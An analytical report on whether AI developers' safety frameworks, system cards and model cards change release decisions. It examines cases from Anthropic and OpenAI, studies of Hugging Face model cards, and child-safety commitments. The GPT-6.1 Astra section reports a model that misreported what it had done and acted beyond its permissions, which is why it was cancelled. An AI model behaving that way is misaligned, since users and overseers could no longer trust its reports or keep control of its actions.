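Many rules are too vague for anyone to tell whether they influenced a decision. If a rule permits both launching and waiting, a company's compliance doesn't show that the rule affected its choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left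 it unclear who had the final say.

| Model | What the developer did | Reason it gave | Rule behind the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Launched it in May 2025 with stricter safeguards | It could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons | Its published framework |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | Postponed it in July 2025 and released it in August | It needed more safety tests | None named |
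| Claude Mythos Preview | Offered it only to selected partners in April 2026 | The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws | None; Anthropic says its framework did not require this |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled it in September 2026 | The model deceived users more and exceeded its permissions | An unspecified safety "bar" |
| Anthropic's newest model | Postponed it by six weeks in November 2026 | Filters against misuse were not good enough | Anthropic's own standard for the filters |

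### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had the clearest published rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, and sorted those measures into levels. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, all its earlier models had launched under level 2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to obtain or make such a weapon, and for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be well below that point.

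Claude Opus 4 fell into this uncertain area. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tests related to such weapons. Some outside testers also found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that level 3 was necessary but could not rule it out, and it launched Opus 4 under level 3 on May 22, 2025.

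Anthropic made substantial changes. It added classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only about biological weapons. It offered rewards to people who found general ways around them. To protect the weights from theft, it used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The classifiers needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked customers' harmless requests.

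Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic launched on the same day, had improved only modestly on the weapons tests, and Anthropic left it at level 2. The difference between the two models' safeguards matched their test results, as the published rule would predict.

After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections, even if it had not yet shown that they were needed. It had seen some improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and expected a later model to reach the threshold soon. The tests of Opus 4 supported that decision but did not prompt it. The rule had its effect months earlier, by giving Anthropic a reason to build the classifiers in advance.

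In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic and led its later revision, writes that he believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for these weapons without something very like the policy. Researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because of pressure from the policy. The work also depended on busy people in other departments, who had to run the classifiers in the live product, handle complaints about blocked requests and decide which customers to exempt. A public goal and a senior officer responsible for it gave them a reason to cooperate.

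This is evidence that the rule had an effect, but Karnofsky says writing had one too. He helped write a report explaining to Anthropic's board and the public why the company believed it met the level 3 standard. He found that collecting the information in one place showed the team where the protections were weakest. Later, when someone proposed changing a classifier or exempting a customer, colleagues often remarked that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

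This is the most direct evidence in any of the five cases that a document affected a developer's behaviour. It comes from one person, who helped design the policy and may be inclined to favour it, and the effect was mostly on decisions after the launch. Still, Karnofsky is frank about the policy's failures, and the remark about having to explain a change is believable, because a report that requires such explanations could restrain people who would otherwise make many small concessions.

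One of those failures concerned security. Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on May 14, eight days before the launch, and in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* a critic accused the company of weakening its promises. Karnofsky says that staff disagreed about what level 3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which Anthropic could probably have met without some of its new controls. The rule was therefore much less of an obstacle to the launch on security than on misuse.

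### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI first planned to release its open-weight model in June 2025. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed the launch by at least several weeks because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). On July 11, a week before the planned launch, Altman postponed it again because OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He did not know how long that would take.

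BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes Altman explaining the delay by saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, making the same point: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released the model in August in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with a model card.

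OpenAI postponed the launch to run the tests, so their results cannot have been the reason for the delay. Altman's announcement mentioned neither a failed test nor a rule that called for a delay. The delay shows that OpenAI was willing to move a launch date to get an answer, as a checkpoint requires. But the stated reason, that nobody can recall downloaded weights, applied whether or not OpenAI intended to publish a card, so it would probably have delayed the model anyway.

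The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows why extra testing was sensible. OpenAI reports results at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, without tools, the larger model scored 50% at low effort and 93% at high effort. People who download a model choose the setting themselves, so a developer who tests only the lower settings could badly underestimate what the model can do.

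### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in training, Claude Mythos Preview seemed likely to be unusually capable. This worried Anthropic, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before opening it to wide internal use. The model passed, and staff received it on February 24, 2026. Further tests showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

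Defenders can use that ability to repair software, and attackers can use it to break in. Anthropic decided to offer the model only to a few partners, including organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. On April 7 it published the system card, its first for a model it had not made generally available.

The finding changed the release, but no written rule obliged Anthropic to act on it. Anthropic states in a footnote to the card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It judged that catastrophic risk remained low, and that the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. One could conclude that the framework failed, because it would have permitted a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. One could also conclude that the framework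 sets a minimum and that Anthropic sensibly did more.

The public card probably did not cause the decision either, since Anthropic published it as a record of that decision. The company had no customers waiting for instructions and could have said much less. The card may have influenced the next release, because Anthropic said it would use the findings when deciding on later models and their safeguards. The Fable models it has since opened to the public do block certain cybersecurity requests. But Anthropic already had the findings, and publishing them mainly helped people outside the company.

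### When a strict rule makes a finding expensive

Anthropic had rewritten its framework shortly before this decision. Anthropic (2026) announced the new version on February 24, the day staff received Mythos Preview. The timing may be a coincidence, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. The new version separated the safeguards the company would pursue whatever its competitors did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It also set public goals, which Anthropic did not treat as hard commitments but would openly grade its progress towards.

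Anthropic said the old policy had led it to build stronger safeguards, but that the policy's thresholds had proved much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished the company had a more powerful model.

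Karnofsky describes how this uncertainty can put pressure on a finding. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow its work, greatly damaging the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but wanted to remove the pressure.

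Safety documentation is hard to use as a checkpoint. A developer can report a bad result honestly and still launch if nothing follows from it, but if the consequences are large, the people writing the report have a reason to find a better result, especially when the evidence is unclear. Removing the consequences makes honesty easier, as Karnofsky argues, but it also removes much of the reason to expect the document to change a launch. Having outsiders judge the evidence would address the problem more directly, and Anthropic's new policy requires outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances.

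### Two models held back in late 2026

OpenAI went further in September 2026 and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, for *The Wall Street Journal*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

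Documentation may have helped by providing a baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, has sections on deceiving users and on obeying restrictions, so outsiders could have compared a new model's results with the old ones and noticed a decline. But OpenAI could make that comparison from its own records of the earlier tests, without a public card.

The reported reasons for the decision were deception and exceeding permissions, so the limit OpenAI had set with GPT-6 Astra on how hard a model's reasoning could become to monitor does not seem to have been the deciding factor. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and the company listened. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, with a system card that includes a section headed "Blocker Deception".

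Anthropic announced a delay of its own on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It may extend the delay in January if it is not satisfied. Amodei said that the evaluators METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. This access may let them see a bad result while the company can still act on it.

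In February, Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would significantly pause or slow its AI development on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The two later decisions do not quite contradict this, because six weeks is short and OpenAI turned to its next model instead of stopping work. But they show that a company will sometimes give up or postpone revenue from a finished model after a bad test result. The critics' claim that companies decide on launches before the safety findings arrive is too simple for these cases.

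### GovAI's count of delays in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It checked whether each release reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

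GovAI then used public sources to judge the most likely main cause of each delay. It tentatively attributed 56 of 68 cases to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, poor support for local languages or an unfinished product. The 68 cases seem to count a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. Meta had the highest rate, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU.

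These figures are weak evidence that legal duties to document often change releases. The main regulatory cause of delay was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data, and models that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models. A company that keeps a model out of Europe because it may have had no right to use the training data is responding to a limit on training, and a better report would not remove that limit. Data protection law also requires companies to write some risk assessments, but a count of regulatory delays cannot separate the effect of writing them from the law's other effects.

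GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, also stressed that data protection law was the main cause of delays. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, including the documentation duties, applied only during the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the period had ended. GovAI's study therefore cannot show whether the documentation duties will delay models now that the Commission can impose fines.

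GovAI's comparison of the EU and the UK may be its most useful result for this question. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, but the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because European regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If that is right, the wording of a rule matters less to a release than what the company expects a regulator to do.

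GovAI measured each release against the American one, so a model that its developer delayed everywhere does not count as late. The figures would not include OpenAI's postponement of its open-weight model, or the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra even if that had fallen within the period. The causes of delays are also uncertain, because public sources include companies' own explanations, and a company whose product is not ready may prefer to blame a regulator. Euronews (2026) reported that technology companies increasingly name EU rules as the main reason for late products.

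### Other reasons to hold a model back

Commercial timing could explain some release decisions that companies attribute to safety. OpenAI had already delayed its open-weight model once for a reason unrelated to safety. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a rival open-weight model, Kimi K2, in the week of the second delay. OpenAI might have wanted time to improve its own model, although a strong competitor is also a reason to hurry. There is no direct evidence that Kimi K2 affected the decision.

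The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI's business less than the headlines implied. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Customers already had a new model, and a better one was on its way. Releasing an unreliable agent can also be bad business, since people will not pay for software that misreports its own work. If so, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to cancel, and the decision is weak evidence of what it would do if the two conflicted.

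Security better explains Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview to everyone than a duty to document does. With a general release, attackers could have used the model before software companies had repaired the flaws it found. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts this with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early text generator that turned out to be harmless. OpenAI acted on a general fear of the unknown, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific ability. That makes the test result more important, but it would have been equally alarming in a private memo. Governments can also intervene on security grounds, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

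Companies also gain publicity from holding back a model, because it suggests that the product is powerful and its maker responsible. *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, lists more than a dozen news reports from within five days of the July 2025 delay. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). It also came during a wider push within the industry to slow the development of autonomous systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Amodei said he hoped Anthropic's example would put pressure on other companies, and he called for new laws in the same essay.

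Publicity is a good explanation for why a company announces a delay, but it explains the delay itself less well. Anthropic could have advertised Mythos Preview's abilities and still sold access widely, and OpenAI would surely have had an easier conference with a new model to show. The companies had real test results and gave up something because of them. But none of the explanations, including the most favourable one, requires that a published card caused the change.

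### Models that leave no public record

When a developer abandons a model before announcing it, there is normally no model card or news report. Documentation could have its greatest effect at this stage, because an internal memo during training might persuade a team to start again. Outsiders would see only the next model, and they would also miss cases in which someone documented a serious problem and a manager released the model anyway.

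Even published cards can omit such changes. Anthropic says the tests in the Mythos Preview card used the final version unless otherwise stated. This is reasonable, since readers mostly want to know about the finished model, but the card may leave out faults the company found and fixed earlier.

The US government has some of the missing evidence. According to the newsletter AI Central, a US agency has reported completing more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased frontier systems. The agency could greatly improve on a list of cases assembled from the news by disclosing how many of those systems were later released and how many were changed first, without revealing the tests themselves.

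The five cases above all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which reflects where public explanations are available more than which companies hold models back. Google, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer may have changed or dropped models for safety reasons without publicizing it. Comparing the five cases with the many launches that went ahead on time would not give a success rate either, since some of those launches may have gone smoothly only because a written finding had led to an earlier fix.

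A better record would begin before the launch decision and cover every model put forward for approval, including those the public never heard of. The company would note the planned release date, the findings the approvers received, when they received them and what they decided. An auditor could then compare models with similar test results to see whether written warnings affected the decisions.

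## Does documentation work when the model weights can be downloaded?

A pre-release check matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones because developers can't change copies that others have downloaded. OpenAI gave this reason for postponing its open-weight model in 2025. The check is also harder to apply to open-weight models, because many come from one person or a small team who can upload the files to a host without anyone's approval.

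One difficulty is the number of models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face. Developers added about 1.15 million of them in 2025, or more than 3,000 a day. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each new model, which is enough time to read its card but not to test the model, Hugging Face would need about 65 reviewers working eight hours a day, every day of the week.

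Small developers also lack the help that a good model card requires. According to Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, a complete card needs input from a developer, a project organizer and a "sociotechnic", someone who studies how technology and society interact, such as a lawyer or an ethicist. Hugging Face accepts that one person may fill more than one role, but a hobbyist has to fill all three.

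Altered versions are another problem. People train a model further, merge it with another or compress it to run on a smaller computer, then upload the result as a new model. The new page may lack the original card, or may repeat its safety claims even when further training has weakened the model's refusals.

### What the cards contain

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card, 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields, and only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids.

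The most popular of these models were no better documented than the rest. Chae and colleagues compared each model's downloads with the number of safety-related words in its model card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in that number, and the developer's identity was a much better predictor.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 66,909 models in *Learning From the Best* and found that the top tenth by downloads had a median card length of 451 words, compared with 234 for the bottom 80%. This does not necessarily contradict Chae and colleagues' findings. The word counts cover the whole card, and the popular models' cards also had more code examples and links, so their developers may just write more about how to use the models. Chae and colleagues also looked only at the very top of the rankings, where even the lowest-ranked model has a great many users.

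Their method counts words without considering what they mean. The word list comes from US government guidance on AI risk and includes many ordinary words. "Capabilities" counts toward both weapons and information security, so a card that mentions a model's "multilingual capabilities" scores in both categories. "Environment" counts as environmental impact even in instructions for installing software. This probably explains why 256 of the 500 cards appear to discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, while only 183 appear to discuss bias. The list also omits "jailbreak", "red team" and even "safety", so the method can miss a card that describes real tests. The 75.2% figure seems to depend on the same list and is probably too high.

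Other studies have produced very different figures.

| Study | Models examined | What counted as safety information | Share of models or cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | The 500 most downloaded, January 2026 | Apparently, any word on the safety list | 75.2% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards of various kinds, 2025 | Any coverage of safety evaluation, even superficial | About 65% |
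| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, 2026 | A safety-risk entry that an automated tool could extract | 9.76% |
| Rao and colleagues | All 461,181 cards on the site, July 2024 | A section on risks, limitations, bias or misuse | 14%, or about 2% with any content |

Mamirov and colleagues checked whether each card covered a topic in detail or only mentioned it, which a word count cannot show. More than 90% of the 100 cards they reviewed covered the model's architecture and test scores. The cards that did cover safety evaluation often did so superficially.

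Erfan and colleagues probably undercounted the documentation. They used a tool that converts each model's page into a standard inventory. Across 97,940 models, it found a statement of limitations for 16.74%, a meaningful description for 0.22%, and a statement of intended use for none. The last figure cannot be right, since intended use is a standard heading in model cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which entries appear. Their comparisons between kinds of model are more useful than the totals. About 7% of the 1,648 text-to-image models, the kind that most worries child-safety groups, had a safety-risk entry.

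*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found 64,116 model cards with a section on risks, but in 52,983 of these the developer had left Hugging Face's template text unfilled. Only 9,668 cards had any real content about risk, and most of those repeated text from other cards. Removing duplicates left 2,672 cards. A snapshot from 2022 was smaller but better, with real content in about 13% of its cards. Rao and colleagues suggest that developers who adapt a well-known model often reuse its risk section.

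The figures therefore differ mainly because the studies looked at different models and set different standards. Someone who downloads a famous company's model will probably find some mention of safety, but someone who picks a model at random probably won't. A host that wanted to screen models by their cards would have to deal with every model it hosts.

Even completed sections tend to neglect misuse. Rao and colleagues report that only 4% of the risks developers mentioned concerned malicious use, although malicious use accounted for more than 22% of the cases in a public database of AI incidents. Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical faults. A user who finds one of these problems can often work around it, but the victim of a malicious user never chose the model or read its card.

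### What Hugging Face requires

Hugging Face tells developers in its *Model Cards* guide that a card "should describe" the model, its intended uses and limitations, its training, its datasets and its test results. Hugging Face doesn't require any of this for publication, and in July 2024 about 40% of the models on the site had no card. Developers can also add a licence, the name of the model they started from, and a tag warning that the model is not for all audiences, though users can click past the warning.

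In its *Model(s) Release Checklist*, Hugging Face advises developers who are making a private model public to document its limitations, biases and ethical considerations, and offers a button that fills the model card with placeholder text. For models with possible harmful uses, it suggests "gated access", which lets the developer set conditions that users must meet before downloading. The checklist has entries for sample pictures and carbon emissions but none for child safety, although Hugging Face helped write the white paper that asks hosts to collect answers about child safety before listing a model.

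Hugging Face has one binding rule about child safety. In November 2025, the Australian online safety regulator, eSafety, announced that the company had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make sexual images of children, including real children. Before uploading, account holders must now take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that anyone will use their upload to generate such material, according to a copy of the policy captured by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks platforms' terms. eSafety says the rule applies to all account holders, while ConductAtlas labels it a rule for Australian users.

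This duty comes close to the checkpoint that child-safety groups want, but uploaders don't have to write down which steps they took. When Hugging Face learns of a breach, from a user's report or its own checks, it must enforce the rule or eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but by then the model is already public. If uploaders had to describe their steps in the model card, Hugging Face could at least search for blank answers on the day of the upload.

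Enforcement after publication has left serious gaps. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face produced fake nude pictures without any attempt to get around safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Some of the pictures were of children. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the site whose file names made it clear that they were for making pornographic images of female celebrities. These models broke Hugging Face's content policy, and a reviewer could have seen this from the file names without a model card.

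In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, Hugging Face describes a button for reporting models and says it writes thorough cards for its most-downloaded models. These cards help many users, but by the time a model is among the most downloaded, many people have already copied it.

### Google, Alibaba and a closed model

The safety documentation for an open-weight model can depend heavily on its developer. Two model families popular at the start of 2026 were Gemma, from Google, and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the study by Chae and colleagues, Google's model cards were among the densest in safety-related words, while Qwen's were mostly near the bottom. Of the 500 models, 96 were Qwen models and 17 were Gemma models.

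Google's and Alibaba's rules of use differ less than their model cards suggest. Google has a prohibited-use policy, and the Gemma cards refer to it. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen that covers high-risk uses and the protection of minors, but neither the Qwen cards nor the licences mention it, so someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face could read the whole page without learning that the policy exists.

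Both families' cards contain much less than Anthropic's system card for its closed models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. That card is more than 200 pages long and has labels showing which tests used the extra safeguards. Such labels would be even more useful for open weights, because users of a downloaded model can remove the safeguards.

A company can release a model's weights and still document it well. When Mamirov and colleagues scored developers' public documentation, Meta, which had released Llama 4 as an open-weight model, scored around 80%, level with Anthropic. Smaller developers mostly scored between 40% and 65%. But the researchers gave credit for anything a web search could find, including company blogs and technical reports. Someone who finds an altered copy of Llama on a third party's page may see none of that material.

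### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a fairly informative model card that left out the most important fact about its training data. Runway released the model on Hugging Face in 2022, with funding from Stability AI. Its page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, collected about 11,000 likes. The licence forbade illegal and exploitative uses.

The card's text survives in copies such as the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* on Hugging Face. It lists the training data as LAION-2B, part of a huge index of online pictures and captions compiled by the nonprofit LAION. It also describes a "safety checker", a separate program that compares each finished picture with a hidden list of unsuitable concepts. The developers intended people to use the model with the checker, but anyone running the files on their own computer could leave it out.

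In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, LAION's full index (Fortune, 2023). Outside organisations confirmed about a third of them (404 Media). *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* concluded that models such as Stable Diffusion had been trained on real abuse images. Experts had previously thought that image models produced abuse images only by combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children. The count covers the whole index, so it does not show how many of those images Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on.

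The card did help in one way. It named the dataset, so anyone who read the Stanford findings could tell that they applied to this model. A card that said only "images from the internet" would have hidden the connection. But naming a dataset is much easier than checking it. Child-protection organisations already knew of hundreds of the images, and comparing the dataset with their lists of digital fingerprints before training could have found many of them. Thorn's questions include whether the developer made that check, and a truthful answer might have exposed the problem in 2022.

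LAION withdrew its dataset immediately after the Stanford report and published a cleaned version eight months later. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, stayed on its original page throughout that time. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's work and called for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn as well. Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 in late August 2024, days after a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the company why it was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

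Removing the page did not remove the model. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) lists both Hugging Face and Civitai among the platforms that had hosted it. The surviving copies on Hugging Face treat the card in different ways:

- A mirror of Runway's page keeps the card, with later changes marked in red or green. A notice on this *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* on Hugging Face explains that its owners have no connection with Runway.
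- An archive page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5* on Hugging Face, offers a file identical to the original. In place of the card is a short note explaining that the model is old and that the page preserves it for technical reasons and for access.
- Another user has copied the archive, note included, to a second *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page on Hugging Face.

Someone who finds the archive page gets the same model that Runway withdrew, but without the card's sections on training data and the safety checker. The people who made the archive may have had good reasons, such as reproducing old experiments. Hugging Face had no rule requiring them to keep the warnings with the model.

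404 Media found that users have done the same with models that Civitai deleted. They uploaded copies to Hugging Face and built a separate website where anyone can search for a working copy by the model's name, old address or digital fingerprint. Hugging Face could find exact copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the fingerprint matching that Thorn recommends, but the archive page also offers a version in a smaller number format, which has a different fingerprint.

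### A card that records a model's ancestry

Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" to deal with this loss of information. The card records which model the developer started from, what changes they made, and which other models influenced the training indirectly, such as a closed model that generated some of the training examples or scored the new model's answers. The new model can pick up another model's refusal habits in this way without copying any of its weights, and users currently have no reliable way to find out.

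The developer then describes how the model responds to direct harmful requests, to the same requests presented as fiction, and to pressure over several turns of conversation. In a section only for open weights, the developer states whether it tried to remove the model's safeguards by further training and, if so, how little effort that took. Anyone who alters the model must update or replace the card and test the model's safety again.

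This would be much better than an unfilled template, but it would not have caught the fault in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The child-safety section has four items. Two cover whether the model refuses harmful requests, which suits a chatbot better than an image generator. The other two cover whether the developer applied age-appropriate filters and tested the model on child-safety scenarios. The form also covers whether the developer documented the data sources and filtered the synthetic data, but not whether anyone searched the training data for abuse material. Runway could have truthfully ticked the box for documented sources. Adding Thorn's questions about training data would fill the gap.

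The safety card is also voluntary, so Chae and colleagues combine it with use policies and licences. Most developers of popular open-weight models use a standard open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which gives everyone broad rights to use, change and pass on the work. If the developer publishes a separate list of forbidden uses, the licence may override it. American courts have also been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to when users had no real notice of them.

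The proposed solution is a revised Apache licence with the use policy attached, so that anyone who accepts the licence also accepts the policy. The model card would replace the copyright notice. The current licence requires people to keep copyright notices when they pass on the work, so the revised one should require them to keep the card. Whoever archived Stable Diffusion 1.5 would then have had to include Runway's card.

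It is unclear whether courts would enforce such a licence. Open-source licences depend on copyright, and Chae and colleagues think that copyright may not protect model weights, because no human wrote them. A developer would also struggle to find out what people do with files on their own computers. Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence restricted its use, and offenders ignored it. Companies and hosts have lawyers and something to lose, so a binding licence is more likely to influence them.

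### Objections to the proposal

Open-source advocates object on principle to restrictions on use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not approve licences that discriminate against any "field of endeavor". Under that definition, a licence that forbids military or medical uses is not open source, even if the restriction is sensible. The principle is also practical, because it lets people build on open software without checking whether its author approves of their work. If every developer wrote a different list of forbidden uses, someone who merged several models would have to comply with all of their lists.

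The EU's exemption for open models gives developers another reason to keep the standard licences, because it covers only models released under a free and open-source licence. A developer who switched to a licence with use restrictions could lose the exemption and have to produce more documentation than a rival who imposed no restrictions.

Neither point is an argument against the safety card itself, because a record of ancestry and test results imposes no restrictions and so can be published under any licence. Some researchers may still fear that new paperwork will discourage open research, but Chae and colleagues reply that clearer rules would reduce legal uncertainty and standard disclosures would make models easier to compare. They also warn that governments may impose stricter rules if developers do too little voluntarily.

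A stronger objection is that the card takes a lot of work to fill in. Chae and colleagues cite research showing that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and crowd out more useful information. They answer that model card readers are technically skilled, which may be true but does not help the hobbyist who has to write the card. The proposed form has nine numbered sections and dozens of boxes, while tens of thousands of developers left a much simpler template blank.

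A short mandatory form would probably achieve more than a long optional one, at least for the models most likely to harm children. Hugging Face could require developers of image and video models to name the original model, state whether they checked the training data for abuse material, and describe the steps the site's terms already require them to take. Software could reject blank answers before the model went public. Staff could then read the answers only for models that attract users, rather than review every upload. In the sample Erfan and colleagues studied, only 1,648 text-to-image models had passed 100 downloads. At ten minutes per model, one person could read all of their answers in about seven weeks.

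## Have companies kept their promise to document child safety?

A short compulsory form would collect information from uploaders that several large AI companies have already voluntarily promised to provide. In April 2024, companies joining Thorn and All Tech Is Human's Safety by Design initiative said they would "endeavor to provide" information about their models, including a section on the steps they had taken to stop people using the models for sexual harm to children. Eleven companies have now signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI.

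The companies also agreed to report on their progress. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Thorn's first annual report, collects what they reported for April 2024 to April 2025. Some companies answered a survey, some supplied links to reports they had published, and some did both. Thorn did not confirm, investigate or audit any of this information.

Companies promised to "endeavor" to document child safety, and that promise is hard to break because a company that tries and fails has still kept it. A more useful measure is how many companies say they have written the child safety section.

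### What the companies told Thorn

| Company | Answer about the child-safety section | Thorn's comparison with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Added one to its model cards during the year | None published |
| Metaphysic | Every dataset and model has a card with the information Thorn suggests | No gap |
| Mistral AI | Waiting for the final details of the EU AI Act | No section yet |
| Civitai | Still considering what to ask developers | No section yet |
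| Google | Publishes model cards and technical reports | None published |
| Meta | Publishes a guide for developers who use its Llama models | None published |
| OpenAI | Encourages responsibility by working closely with its product team | None published |
| Invoke | Does not build models or distribute other people's | No gap |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Stability AI | Referred Thorn to existing reports | None published |

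Only Anthropic and Metaphysic said they had done what the promise describes. Google, Meta and OpenAI answered without mentioning a child-safety section at all.

The last column is weaker evidence against Mistral and Civitai than it looks, because Thorn compared answers with promises only for companies that agreed to it. The column shows no gap for Google, Meta or OpenAI because Thorn published no comparison for them on this point.

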